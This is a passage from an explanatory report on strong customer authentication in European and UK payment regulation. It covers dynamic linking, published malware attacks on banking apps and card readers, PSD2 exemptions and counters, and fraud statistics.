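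If a card reader computed the code, an expert with access to the key can repeat the calculation for both amounts. A match with EUR 120 alone would strongly support the customer. A match with EUR 1,200 would show that someone with the key, probably the customer, had computed a code for that amount. But the bank holds the same key, so a dishonest employee might have produced the code afterwards, and the bank would need to show that its systems prevent this.

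A digital signature removes that doubt because the bank has only the public key, which cannot produce signatures. An outside expert can check the signature without learning any secret. The expert still needs evidence that the key belonged to the customer and that her device displayed the amount it signed. Drimer and colleagues considered a signing device with its own trustworthy display a robust solution, but such devices typically cost USD 100 or more in 2009. Even a perfect device would not prove that she read the display.

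In SPC the signature also covers some of what the browser displayed, including the card's icon and the logos of the bank and the card network. If the shop supplies the icon as a web link, the signature covers only the link, so somebody could later put a different picture at the same address. The W3C therefore notes the advantage of embedding the image itself in the signed data.

The authentication value in 3-D Secure is better evidence for the shop than for the customer's bank (the issuer). It shows that the issuer's server reported a successful authentication, and under card scheme rules the issuer then usually bears the loss if the payment was fraudulent. To prove that the customer took part, the issuer has to use whatever its server recorded when it authenticated her.

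### How the link can fail

The single-use rule and the random value in each record stop a thief from using a genuine code twice. Some systems use a counter instead of a random value. Drimer and colleagues found that this let Barclays tell that a code was unused but not that it was recent. A criminal with a tampered shop terminal could have used a customer's card to compute a code for a transfer to himself and saved it for later. chipTAN's start code prevents this if the bank issues a new one for each order and accepts it only for a short time.

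The details can also change after the customer has signed. A bank might verify the code in one system and make the payment from another, which reads the amount from a database that an attacker has edited after the check. The bank then pays a different sum from the one the customer approved. To prevent this, the system that makes the payment should use the verified record or check the code again immediately before paying.

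A subtler failure occurs when two systems read the same record differently. Suppose a bank joins the amount and the account number without a separator before computing the code. A payment of EUR 120 to account 04567812 and a payment of EUR 1,200 to account 4567812 both become 12004567812. The two payments then have the same code, however strong the cryptography, because the input is identical. Using fixed field lengths or stating the length of each field solves the problem. Number formats can cause similar trouble, since "1.200" means one thousand two hundred in Germany and just over one in Ireland.

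The British card readers had a flaw of this kind. In one mode, the customer typed a random challenge from the bank, and the reader set the amount to zero. In another, the customer typed an amount and an account number, and the reader put the account number in the field used for the challenge in the first mode. A code generated for the challenge 12345678 was therefore also valid as approval of a zero payment to account 12345678. A fraudster could exploit this overlap by persuading a customer to type an account number as a challenge, at least if the customer's bank accepted codes from both modes.

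SPC has a comparable weak point if a bank uses the same key for logins and payments. A fraudulent shop could ask a customer to confirm a small purchase, then send her signature to the bank's login page. If the bank checks that the signature is genuine but not what it was for, the shop gets into her account. The W3C addresses this by including in the signed data a type that the bank must check. It also suggests that banks consider using separate keys for logins and payments.

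All these defences depend on the key belonging to the customer. If a thief enrols his own phone in her name, he can approve payments with valid signatures that pass all the bank's checks. Article 24 of the technical standards therefore requires strong customer authentication when a customer enrols a device remotely. Under Article 25, when a bank delivers credentials remotely, nobody but the customer should be able to obtain more than one of their features through the same channel.

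Enrolment often relies on an older and weaker method. In the W3C's example of SPC registration, the bank confirms the customer's identity with a traditional method such as an SMS code before her device creates the new key. A thief who can receive her texts may be able to register his own key. Drimer and colleagues describe a case in South Africa in which criminals had already obtained the online banking credentials of an institute's finance chief. They used a false ID at a phone shop to get a new SIM card for her number, then used the SMS codes the bank sent to that number to take R90,460, or about GBP 6,000.

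Stripe's product manager suspected that fraudulent enrolment was one reason fraud in the Wise pilot was only slightly lower than for similar transactions. He also cited "friendly fraud", in which genuine customers dispute payments they made themselves.

Keys that can be copied between devices make enrolment harder to control. Many people use passkeys, which are WebAuthn keys that Apple, Google or a password manager can copy to all of a user's devices. Copying is convenient for logins, but Article 7 requires measures to prevent possession elements from being replicated. SPC therefore adds a second key, which the browser creates on each device and never exports. The bank receives a signature from each key and can tell when a payment comes from a new device.

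The bank must then decide whether to trust that device. In a small study that Visa presented to the working group in November 2025, the bank sent a one-time code when a customer first paid from a second device. Mastercard complained at the same meeting about having to authenticate customers twice in such cases. Skipping the extra check would be more convenient, but it would let a thief who had copied the passkey add his own device without further proof of identity.

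Losing a phone creates the same problem, because the customer no longer has the possession element that would normally prove her identity. Article 26 requires banks to apply the enrolment rules again when they renew or reactivate credentials. The bank's process for replacing a lost phone needs to be about as hard to defeat as the signature, because thieves could otherwise get around the signature by reporting phones lost.

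## Showing people what they are approving

Dynamic linking depends on the customer's screen showing the same details that her authentication code covers, which security engineers call "what you see is what you sign." Malware can break this match by changing what the screen shows, and even a correct display is of little use to a customer who doesn't read it. Researchers know much less about how customers behave than about how malware works.

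### What the law asks of the screen

Article 5(2) of the technical standards requires a bank to protect the payment details it shows a customer until she has used the authentication code. If she approves payments by fingerprint, the bank must protect the payee's name on her screen from tampering from the moment she starts a payment until she touches the sensor. The wording is strict, because the bank's measures must "ensure" the integrity of what she sees.

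Article 9 is more lenient. When a phone or other multi-purpose device handles an authentication element or the code, the bank must "mitigate" the risk that somebody has compromised the device. The bank needs a protected environment, checks for tampering, and a way to limit the consequences of any alteration. The European Commission did not include a protected display among these measures.

The two articles are hard to reconcile when malware fully controls the phone. The malware can make the phone display anything, so a bank can reduce the risk but can't ensure that the customer sees the correct payment details.

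According to *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking*, an early version of the EBA's rules called for independent or segregated channels for starting and confirming a payment. Another passage suggested that approving a payment on the phone used to order it would require special security hardware. The EBA dropped both ideas and confirmed that customers may order and approve a payment on one phone.

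### What malware has to control

*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In transaction manipulation, malware changes a payment that the customer has started. In transaction initiation, a thief logs in from his own computer with the customer's stolen password and starts a payment, which malware on the customer's phone then approves.

| Where the customer sees the payment | What malware must control to hide a changed payment | What a thief needs to start his own payment |
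|---|---|---|
| Card reader, with the order placed on a computer | The computer and the reader | Her password and control of the reader |
| App on a phone, with the order placed on a computer | The computer and the phone | Her password and control of the phone |
| SMS on a phone, with the order placed on a computer | The computer and the phone | Her password and access to her texts |
| One or two apps on the phone that places the order | The phone | Control of the phone, and her password if the phone doesn't reveal it |

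A card reader is the hardest of these to compromise, because it has no app store or web browser through which malware could arrive. *Designed to Fail* examines the risk of connecting one to a computer by USB, which makes it more convenient but more exposed.

An SMS appears on a separate device if the customer is banking on a laptop, but malware can reach that device too. *SMS-based One-Time Passwords* (Mulliner, Borgaonkar and colleagues, 2014) reported that smartphone trojans were heavily attacking codes sent by text. If a trojan can read the code, the thief can enter it himself without falsifying the message.

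Putting the banking app and the approval app on one phone removes the second device. The phone's operating system keeps the two apps separate, but malware that controls the operating system controls both. Konoth, Fischer and colleagues (2020) concluded in *SecurePay* that most phone-based schemes separate their two factors only weakly. Their own design shows the payment through a trusted execution environment, a part of the phone that runs code in isolation from the main operating system. This is an improvement, though Hackenjos and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into such environments.

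Hackenjos and colleagues propose a scheme that a thief can defeat only by compromising both of the customer's devices. The customer enters the payment on her computer, which signs a challenge from the bank with its own key. Her phone then shows the payment and signs it with a different key. Since the computer's key replaces the password, a thief who controls only the phone can't log in elsewhere and start a payment.

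They proved this property with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, assuming that the customer compares the details on her phone with the payment she intended. They then dropped that assumption and found that if she approves without comparing, malware on the computer can successfully change her payment. Malware on the phone still fails, because the uninfected computer has already given the bank the correct details.

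The five other schemes in the comparison, including card readers and a German approval app, also fail against malware on the computer if the customer doesn't check that both devices show the same payment details. Even that check isn't enough if the malware has altered the invoice from which she copied the account number, because both devices will then show the thief's account.

### Attacks on German banking apps

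In 2015, Haupert and Müller's *AppTAN (In)Security* demonstrated an attack on transfers that are ordered and approved on the same phone. The attack targeted pushTAN, the approval app of Germany's savings banks. The customer ordered a transfer of EUR 0.10 to the tax office, and the app showed her those details. She could see only from her account statement that EUR 13.37 had gone to Haupert instead.

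The savings banks replied that the attack worked only under laboratory conditions, because the researchers had heavily prepared the phone. The two researchers' later paper, *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking*, partly answers this objection. It describes an attack on three other banks' apps that could work on a phone its owner had not modified, though it required a security flaw that let malware take full control. The malware then changed the payment and falsified the details in both the banking app and the approval app. A fourth bank, Comdirect, escaped this attack because it did not let customers start and approve a payment on the same phone.

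These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not that it is common. The banks said they knew of no claims from customers, and in 2016 only 13% of German online banking users started and confirmed payments on the same device. The apps are about a decade old, so the banks may have fixed those flaws. The general problem is harder to fix because an ordinary app can't reliably inspect the operating system it runs on.

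Some newer malware shows the customer no payment details at all, rather than false ones. Slides from Bern University of Applied Sciences (2024) describe a typical attack by the banking trojan Copybara, which locks the phone's screen, logs in to the banking app, enters a payment and then removes the app. The slides list protection against remote control and a trusted display for confirmations among the countermeasures. A trusted display would help here only if the malware could not press the approval button itself.

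### When a trustworthy display shows too little

A secure display can still leave out what the customer needs to know. RedTeam Pentesting's *Man-in-the-Middle-Angriffe auf das chipTAN comfort-Verfahren im Online-Banking* (2009) tested the German card reader against malware on the customer's computer. For a batch of transfers, the reader showed only the total amount and the number of payments.

Suppose a small firm pays three suppliers a total of EUR 900. Malware on its computer replaces all three account numbers with a thief's before the order reaches the bank. The reader's display correctly shows EUR 900 and three payments, so the owner can't detect the theft however carefully she checks it.

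The same weakness put single transfers at risk. Malware could replace a customer's transfer with a batch containing one payment to the thief. The reader then showed the amount and, in place of the payee's account number, the number 1. The malware also changed the instructions on the bank's web page so that they listed those two details to check. A customer who remembered the usual display might have become suspicious, but the web page matched what the reader showed.

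International account numbers (IBANs) created another gap because the reader showed only six of their characters, and the web page told the customer which positions to compare. Malware could change those instructions to point to positions where the genuine IBAN happened to contain the same characters. The customer would find that all six matched and approve a transfer to the thief.

RedTeam Pentesting still preferred chipTAN to the numbered code lists it was replacing, because with chipTAN malware could not change the amount unnoticed. It advised banks to tell customers exactly what the card reader should display for each type of payment, and eventually to have it display all the details.

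The law has since tied a batch's code to its payees as well as its total. This change alone doesn't stop the attack on the three suppliers, because the malware changed the payees before the bank received them. The bank would link the code to the thief's accounts, and the code would be valid.

Protection against that attack depends on the owner seeing the payees on a screen the malware doesn't control. The EBA asks only that she be able to check the list, and an infected computer can still show her a list of her real suppliers. A phone app has room for the full list, and a bank could make it easier to check by listing first any payees the firm has never paid.

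### Do people notice a changed account number?

The most direct evidence is *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008). According to Electronic Payments International's *SMS password security flawed*, the researchers built a simulated online bank and asked participants to act as its customers. For each transfer, participants received a text message with the payment details and a code, and copied the code into the bank's website. In some transfers the researchers changed the destination account number, as malware would, so the text showed a different account from the one the participant had entered.

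*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), a later paper by three of the researchers, gives the results again. About 21% of the attacks succeeded when half the digits of the account number were different, and 61% succeeded when only one digit out of eight was different. The paper doesn't give the number of participants with these percentages, so it is hard to judge how precise they are.

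The 21% figure is more relevant to real fraud. Only 72 eight-digit numbers differ from a given number by exactly one digit, and a thief would need to control one of those accounts. IBANs make this even harder because they contain check digits, so two valid IBANs of the same length always differ in at least two places. But an IBAN is much longer than eight digits, and people may compare it less thoroughly.

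Letting a fifth of attacks through is a poor result for a security measure that depends on the customer's attention, but an ordinary one-time code would have let every attack through.

An online experiment in *Hacking in the Blind* (2016) produced much worse rates, but in a different setting, the control screens of safety-critical equipment. The attack changed a text field just before the user confirmed the settings. At delays of 10 to 250 milliseconds, each tested on about 80 participants, the attack succeeded in 93% to 96% of cases. It succeeded less often when the change stayed visible for longer.

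The experiment is better evidence about timing than for the claim that 95% of bank customers ignore confirmation screens. Its participants had almost no time to see the change, and may have read the correct value moments earlier. A payment app should lock the details before it lets the customer approve them, and make her start again if anything changes.

People do better when software makes the comparison for them. *IntegriScreen* (2020) describes a phone app that watches the computer's screen through the phone's camera and warns the user about suspicious changes. In a preliminary study, participants filled in ten forms resembling bank transfers, with an IBAN, a name, an amount and a reference. The simulated attacks changed three consecutive characters. Participants caught 51 of 56 attacks (91.1%), although nobody had told them what kinds of attack to expect.

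The tasks and attacks differed from those in the 2008 experiment, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it makes sense that people respond to a warning more reliably than they compare strings of digits. Alzomai and colleagues had proposed a similar system in 2010, in which the phone photographs the payment on the computer screen, converts the picture to text and compares it with the bank's SMS. In their test, 12 people made 60 attempts, and the phone read the details correctly in 49 (about 82%). Phone cameras and text recognition have improved a lot since then.

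Automatic comparison can fail if malware controls both the computer and the phone, because the malware can then change the payment and suppress the warning.

### Names, wording and retyping

The 2008 experiment altered account numbers, so it does not show whether people notice a wrong amount or name more often than a wrong account number. They probably do, because they usually know how much they owe and to whom, but rarely know the IBAN. But the account number is the detail a thief most needs to change, because he can then take the full payment without changing the amount. Showing a name that the bank has checked against the account should therefore help more than showing extra digits, but none of these experiments tested this.

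They didn't compare different wordings of the confirmation either. The attacks on chipTAN are still informative because they succeeded by changing the instructions around a display that the malware could not alter. *Man-in-the-Middle Bank Fraud Attack* (Schneier, 2012) discusses malware that told customers the bank was running a chipTAN "test" and asked them to generate a code for it. A reader that displays "You are paying" beside the amount and the payee would at least contradict that story. Customers can't rely on instructions on the computer, since malware may have written them.

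Another approach is for the customer to type the payment details into her trusted device, as in chipTAN's manual mode. *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, by Kiljan, Vranken and Eekelen, studies this principle, called "what you enter is what you sign". If malware has changed the order, her code won't match it, and the payment fails whether or not she notices the change.

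This is a strong argument for retyping, because a careless customer who only reads a display will approve the wrong payment, but if she has to retype the details, she will usually just get an error. Retyping works only if she copies the details from somewhere the malware can't reach, such as a paper invoice. If she copies them from the infected computer's screen, she may type in the thief's account. Typing a full IBAN for every payment is also tedious, so banks might require it only for large payments to new payees.

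*Towards a Virtual Bank for Evaluating Security Aspects* (2016) describes a way to test the idea. A fictional bank emails participants the payments they should make, alters some of the payments after participants enter them, and asks participants to authorise or deny each one. One group enters the details it signs, while a control group has no authorisation method. A third group that only reads the details would be more informative for a bank choosing between designs, because most customers do that now.

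### From the laboratory to real money

Participants in a simulated bank lose nothing if they approve the wrong payment, so they may check less carefully than they would with their own money. But they also face attacks far more often than real customers do. A customer who has approved hundreds of genuine payments without ever seeing a false one has little reason to keep comparing digits. Alzomai and colleagues expected repeated checking to make users apathetic, and Hackenjos and colleagues warn that asking for too many confirmations could sharply reduce their security benefit. For people who make many payments, habit probably matters more than the money at stake, in which case the laboratory results overestimate how often they would notice a false payment.

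The results also bear on who should pay when a customer misses a changed account number. Alzomai and colleagues argued that banks can't reasonably hold customers responsible for every payment made with a valid code if many people can't use the method correctly. If about one attack in five succeeds even when half the digits are wrong, missing the change looks more like an ordinary mistake than the gross negligence for which a customer can lose her refund.

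## Deciding when a fresh approval is not needed

European payment law never required people to approve every payment afresh. Article 1 of the European Commission's technical standards allows exemptions based on the level of risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, and the payment channel. When a provider uses an exemption for an online payment, the customer produces no authentication code, so nothing ties her approval to the amount and the payee.

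Providers don't have to use the payment exemptions, and many have reason to be careful with them. Under Article 74 of PSD2, a customer whose provider did not ask for strong customer authentication bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment, unless she acted fraudulently.

Card companies and online retailers criticized an early draft of the rules, and Visa warned that the checks could "seriously disrupt" online shopping, according to the treasury news site CTMfile. The EBA then raised the exemption limit for small online payments from EUR 10 to EUR 30 and added exemptions for unattended terminals and for payments that a provider judges to be low-risk.

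### Small sums

Article 16 lets a provider skip strong customer authentication for an online payment of up to EUR 30, subject to a limit on the customer's previous online payments since she last authenticated. The provider can limit either their total value to EUR 100 or their number to five.

The counters prevent someone from using a lost or stolen card indefinitely. The EBA's *Applicability of the low-value contactless exemption to contactless-only devices* gives this reason for the similar counters on contactless payments.

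Suppose a customer has just authenticated a purchase and then makes five small online payments with the same card.

| Payment | Total before it | Total including it | Payments before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 25 | EUR 0 | EUR 25 | 0 |
| EUR 28 | EUR 25 | EUR 53 | 1 |
| EUR 30 | EUR 53 | EUR 83 | 2 |
| EUR 15 | EUR 83 | EUR 98 | 3 |
| EUR 10 | EUR 98 | EUR 108 | 4 |

If her bank counts payments, all five are exempt, because only four came before the last one.

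If her bank tracks the total amount spent, the first four payments are exempt, and the fifth is exempt only if the total excludes the current payment. Article 16 mentions only "previous" payments. The previous four come to EUR 98, so the fifth is exempt and the bank must authenticate the sixth. But the EBA's *Contactless payments at point of sale*, which also covers Article 16, allows a long run of payments only if "the sum of all these transactions" is below EUR 100. The fifth payment brings the sum to EUR 108, so on that wording the bank must authenticate it.

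The EBA's wording also seems stricter on the number of payments. Article 16 allows up to five previous payments since the last authentication, so it would exempt a sixth, whereas the EBA requires "less than five".

The literal reading of Article 16 looks stronger because the regulation is binding, unlike the EBA's answer. The bank had also asked a different question, whether it could choose between the two counters, so the EBA may not have worded its answer carefully on this point. In practice, a cautious bank can include the current payment, because the EBA lets banks ask for authentication before a limit is reached.

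The choice between the literal reading and the EBA's wording makes little difference to how much a thief could spend. On the literal reading, he could spend at most EUR 130 if the limit is on the total amount, or EUR 180 if it is on the number of payments. The EBA's wording lowers each figure by about EUR 30.

In *Application of limits for Strong customer authentication (SCA) exemption*, the EBA suggests that banks pick one counter and keep to it, since switching may confuse customers. It says a bank that decides payment by payment must check both counters and authenticate the customer as soon as either reaches its limit.

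A counter also needs rules about whose payments it includes. A bank with many family accounts asked whether each family member should have a separate allowance. The EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* rejects this and instead requires a separate counter for each payment instrument. Two people who share one card therefore share its allowance, and any additional card has its own.

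Another questioner worried that a thief's declined attempts could use up the genuine customer's allowance of payments without fresh authentication. The EBA's *Unsuccessful authentications and declined transactions effect on the counters* requires banks to count successfully initiated payments and allows them to count failed attempts too.

### Trusted payees and repeated payments

Some exemptions rely on an approval that the customer gave earlier. Under Article 13, she can ask her bank to keep a list of trusted payees. She must authenticate when she creates or changes the list, but the bank can then let her pay anyone on it without authenticating again. Article 13 doesn't limit the size of each payment, the number of payments or their total value. A tenant who has listed her landlord could pay him EUR 900 or EUR 9,000 in the same way, and her bank would have to rely on its fraud monitoring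 to question the larger sum.

That makes adding a payee to the list far more consequential than making a single payment. Hungary's central bank reported a fraud that exploited this, according to Vixio's *EBA Publishes Latest PSD2 Q&As*. Fraudsters with a customer's stolen credentials set up a mobile app, started a payment for a tiny amount, and ticked a checkbox that made their own account a trusted payee. The central bank asked whether one authentication could cover both actions, and whether the customer's bank had to tell her about both before she approved.

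A customer who sees only "Pay EUR 1" has no reason to suspect that she is also giving up later checks. Whether or not the law requires it, a bank should show the change to her list of trusted beneficiaries separately and say that future payments may need no approval.

Article 14 is narrower, covering a series of payments with the same amount and the same payee, such as a standing order for rent. The customer authenticates when she creates, amends or first starts the series, and the bank can then make the later payments without asking her. If the rent rises from EUR 900 to EUR 930, she has to authenticate the change. A thief who took over her account would also have to authenticate before he could redirect the payments to himself.

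Article 15 exempts transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank, where the money stays in her name.

### Tolls, contactless cards and company systems

Strong customer authentication can itself cause problems. Article 12 exempts transport fares and parking fees paid at unattended terminals, whatever the amount. The accompanying guidance mentions queues and possible accidents at toll gates, where a driver looking for her phone would hold up everyone behind her.

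Article 11 exempts contactless shop payments of up to EUR 50 each. Its counters, which work like those for small online payments, have limits of EUR 150 or five payments. The online limits are lower because remote payments carry a higher risk.

Article 17 contains a separate exemption for companies. A firm's accounting software may send hundreds of supplier payments to the bank at night, when no employee is there to authenticate them. The bank can skip strong customer authentication if the firm uses a dedicated process or protocol that is closed to consumers, and if the national supervisor is satisfied that it is at least as secure as PSD2 requires. The article doesn't prescribe how to achieve that security or set a maximum payment amount. Under this exemption, a supervisor's judgement about the whole system replaces a person's approval of each payment.

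### Low measured risk

The most elaborate exemption is in Article 18, which lets a provider skip the check for online payments that its own analysis rates as low-risk. To use it, the provider must keep fraud down. Under the Annex to the technical standards, a provider with a lower fraud rate may exempt larger payments.

| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Maximum fraud rate for online card payments | Maximum fraud rate for online credit transfers |
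|---|---|---|
| EUR 100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| EUR 250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| EUR 500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of unauthorised or fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Stolen money counts even if the provider later recovers it.

Suppose a bank's customers make EUR 200 million of online card payments in 90 days, of which EUR 100,000 is fraudulent. The fraud rate is 0.05%, so the bank may exempt payments of up to EUR 250. To exempt payments of up to EUR 500, it would have to cut fraud to EUR 20,000.

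Suppose fraud rises to EUR 160,000, or 0.08%. The bank must report this to its supervisor immediately and explain how it will lower the rate. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the bank loses the exemption for payments between EUR 100 and EUR 250, though it can still exempt smaller ones. It can return to the higher limit once the rate has been at or below 0.06% for one quarter and it has given the supervisor evidence of the improvement.

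To use the exemption, the bank must have a low fraud rate and must also calculate a risk score for each payment from the customer's past spending, her payment history and other factors. It cannot use the exemption if it finds abnormal behaviour, unusual information about her device, signs of malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for her or a high-risk location for the payee. An auditor must examine the bank's method and its reported fraud rates at least once a year.

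The fraud rate covers payments that customers authenticated and payments under other exemptions. A bank that is careless with its trusted-payee lists can therefore lose the right to exempt low-risk payments. This is sensible because the bank could otherwise improve its figures by moving its riskiest payments to another exemption.

The main weakness of the table is delay. A new kind of fraud could keep a bank over its limit for almost six months before the bank has to stop using the exemption. Until then, customers depend on the real-time analysis, which the fraudsters may have learned to evade.

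### Payments outside the requirement

A gym that charges a member's card EUR 40 a month doesn't need any of these exemptions. Article 97 of PSD2 requires authentication when the payer initiates a payment, but the gym's charge is a merchant-initiated transaction, which the payee triggers under an earlier agreement without the payer taking part. The research firm Aite-Novarica made the same distinction in its note on the draft standards. It placed direct debits and charges to a stored card outside the rules, and ordinary card purchases, which the payer initiates through the shop, within them.

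A payment outside the requirement doesn't have to meet the conditions of an exemption, so the gym's charge can be above EUR 30, vary from month to month and continue for years. The fraud-rate formula in Article 19 also covers only payments that are authenticated or exempt. Read literally, it excludes fraud on merchant-initiated transactions, so such fraud would not cause the bank to lose its right to exempt low-risk payments.

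Most of the protection has to come when the member signs up. Article 97(1) also covers other risky remote actions, and giving a business standing access to a card online is a clear example. The member should therefore have to authenticate once, when she gives the gym its mandate.

Dynamic linking gives a customer limited protection when she signs up for a subscription, because Article 97(2) applies it only to the initiation of a payment. If she pays EUR 1 for a trial month, her authentication code is specific to EUR 1. If she pays nothing at sign-up, the law doesn't require the code to be specific to any amount. Her protection against the later charges of EUR 40 depends on the terms she accepted and on her right to a refund of unexpectedly large charges. A better design would show her the EUR 40, the monthly schedule and any maximum at sign-up, and have the bank refuse charges outside those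 terms.

Telephone orders are also outside the requirement. When a customer reads her card number to a hotel receptionist, she has not placed the order electronically, even if the receptionist then types the number into a terminal. Recital 95 of PSD2 lists telephone orders among the payments that don't seem to need the same level of protection, but the directive doesn't define them. *Chat and app orders are not MOTO* (Berryman, 2026) is wrong that PSD2 never mentions them.

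That lack of a definition leaves room for abuse. If a shop labels an online order as a telephone order, the customer's bank may let it through without a check. The Council's text for the PSR refers to "abusive reliance" on both telephone orders and merchant-initiated transactions. It defines a mail or telephone order as one the customer places by non-digital means, even if the other steps are digital.

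As Berryman reads the text, a card number spoken on the phone counts as a telephone order, but one typed into a chat window or given to a shopping agent in an app does not. Even for a telephone order, the payer's bank would have to carry out security checks that allow some form of authentication.

### What the checks cost

Online card payments were not ready for the new rules on 14 September 2019, when the technical standards began to apply. In a June 2019 opinion on the elements of strong customer authentication, the EBA had allowed national supervisors to give firms limited extra time. It later set the deadline at 31 December 2020. The UK's final deadline for online shopping was 14 March 2022.

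The delay happened because banks were legally responsible for authentication but could not carry it out during a purchase unless the shop's checkout supported it. Thousands of shops that payment supervisors did not regulate had to change their software. If banks had enforced the rules on the first day, they would have had to decline genuine purchases from every shop that was not ready.

British officials accept that the technical standards have drawbacks as well as benefits. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) cites an independent review which found that the standards had reduced fraud but created "burdensome frictions" for customers.

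Regulators have responded most clearly to people giving up on authentication by relaxing the rules on access to account data. Customers who used a budgeting app, for example, used to have to reauthenticate with their bank every 90 days to keep the app connected. The FCA scrapped this requirement in the UK partly because it increased "the likelihood of customers dropping off", according to FStech's *UK watchdog scraps 90-day reauthentication rule for Open Banking*. Customers still have to authenticate when they first connect an app. The EU kept a periodic check but lengthened the interval to 180 days, and it now forbids banks from asking more often unless they have evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access.

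The gains in the Stripe and Wise pilot suggest that some people who wanted to pay failed or gave up when asked for a one-time code. But these are company figures from one service, and they compare two methods of authentication, so they don't show how many purchases would have gone through with no check.

Other customers may be unable to pass the check at all. A bank that approves payments only through its app excludes people without a smartphone, and a code sent by text is little use in a house with no mobile signal. A card reader solves both problems, but it is an extra device to buy, post and replace. The Commission's 2023 proposal for the PSR would have prohibited banks from making authentication depend on owning a smartphone. This rule would be worthwhile because people who can't authenticate can pay online only when their bank happens to grant an exemption.

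Some payment stickers and smartwatches cannot authenticate their owner, so a questioner asked the EBA whether she could reset the contactless counter in her bank's app. The EBA allowed her to use an app, but only as part of the next payment. Even an owner with a suitable phone therefore cannot reset the counter at home before going shopping, and may have to open the app at the till.

### Fixed limits or the provider's judgement

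The UK has started to replace fixed limits with the provider's own judgement. Until March 2026, its contactless exemption covered payments of up to GBP 100, with cumulative limits of GBP 300 or five payments. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) removed all three limits. Since 19 March, providers have been able to skip authentication for any contactless payment they identify as low-risk.

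The FCA argued that scrapping the contactless limit would let banks respond more flexibly to inflation, customers' habits and new technology, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. A fixed limit gets tighter as prices rise, and it applies equally to a customer at her usual supermarket and a stranger using her card in another city.

The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to FCA Engagement Paper on Contactless Payments* (2025) had supported a more structured exemption, based on "objective recorded fraud criteria" like the one for low-risk online payments. The new article sets no reference fraud rate or maximum payment.

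Other safeguards remain. Banks must still refund customers for unauthorised payments, and the FCA encourages banks to let customers set their own contactless limit or turn the feature off (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA statement on contactless limits*). A provider's view that a payment is low-risk must be reasonable (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA updates guidance in Payment Services and Electronic Money Approach Document*, 2026). A significant rise in fraud could be a sign that a provider is exempting payments it shouldn't (Lewis Silkin, *Contactless payments*, 2026).

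Banks were slow to use their new freedom. UK Finance, their trade association, told customers in *Contactless cards information* that most of them would see no immediate change. Perhaps refunds make banks cautious, or perhaps they had not yet decided what to do. It is too early to call the reform a success or a failure.

Contactless payments don't need dynamic linking, so what the UK decides about online payments matters more. The government has committed to revoking the authentication requirements in its payment regulations so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes. The Treasury's wider consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*. The *Payments Forward Plan* (2026) schedules the government's response for the last quarter of 2026.

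The case for relying on the provider's judgement is strongest where the provider pays for its own mistakes. The refund rule makes it pay for many of them, but a customer has to notice a fraudulent payment before she can claim, and small ones are easy to miss on a long statement. Fraud that nobody reports costs the provider nothing and doesn't appear in its fraud rate. A counter limits these losses even when nobody notices them.

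Fixed limits are also easier to explain and enforce than a risk model, which neither customers nor supervisors can easily inspect. A customer can understand that payments of up to EUR 30 need no check until they total more than EUR 100, and a supervisor can test whether the bank followed that rule.

Article 18 is a reasonable compromise between the two. It lets the provider's model decide on each payment, but caps the amount and withdraws the permission automatically when fraud stays too high. Under the UK's contactless rule, a supervisor has to notice the rise in fraud, decide that the provider's judgement was unreasonable, and act.

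## Measuring the effect on fraud

European payment providers must report how much fraud they find and whether the customer had authenticated the payments concerned. Their figures are good evidence that strong customer authentication reduces card fraud. The evidence is weak for bank transfers, where thieves increasingly get the customer to complete the authentication for them. Because the figures cover strong customer authentication as a whole, they don't show how much of the benefit comes from dynamic linking.

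### What the European figures count

The main source is the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB). Payment providers send fraud figures to national authorities every six months, and the authorities pass the totals on to the EBA and ECB. The report covers 2022 to 2024 and nearly all of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Its card figures cover payments made with cards issued in the EEA, wherever the shop is.

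Fraud came to EUR 4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023. That was about 0.002% of the value of all payments, a share that has been stable since 2022.

| Type of payment, 2024 | Value of fraud | Share of payment value | Average fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | EUR 2,516 million | 0.001% | EUR 2,155 |
| Card payments | EUR 1,294 million | 0.033% | EUR 76 |
| Cash withdrawals | EUR 136 million | 0.010% | EUR 363 |
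| Direct debits | EUR 112 million | 0.001% | EUR 1,516 |
| E-money | EUR 102 million | 0.018% | EUR 105 |

The EUR 4.2 billion is the value of the fraudulent payments, not the amount finally lost. Providers recover some of the money, and reported losses of about EUR 3.8 billion for 2024. They may record a loss long after the fraud, which probably explains why card losses in 2024 (EUR 1.33 billion) were slightly higher than the value of card fraud (EUR 1.29 billion).

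Both figures depend on providers noticing fraud and classifying it correctly. Several countries have yet to correct errors in the data they submitted. Direct debit fraud is probably undercounted, because a customer can get a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason, and the provider doesn't have to check for fraud.

### Fraud with and without authentication

In 2024, customers authenticated 77% of electronic credit transfers and 64% of card payments by value. They authenticated only 40% of card payments by number, mainly because so many people tap a card in a shop without entering a PIN.

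Within the EEA, card payments made without strong customer authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. When the shop's payment provider was outside the EEA, the rate without authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. But authenticated credit transfers had more fraud than exempt ones.

Both groups behind the factor of two for cards include payments in shops, so it is not a like-for-like comparison of online purchases. The mix matters because remote card payments, most of them online, had a fraud rate of 0.091%, 13 times the rate for payments in person. Remote payments made up 28% of card spending and 83% of card fraud.

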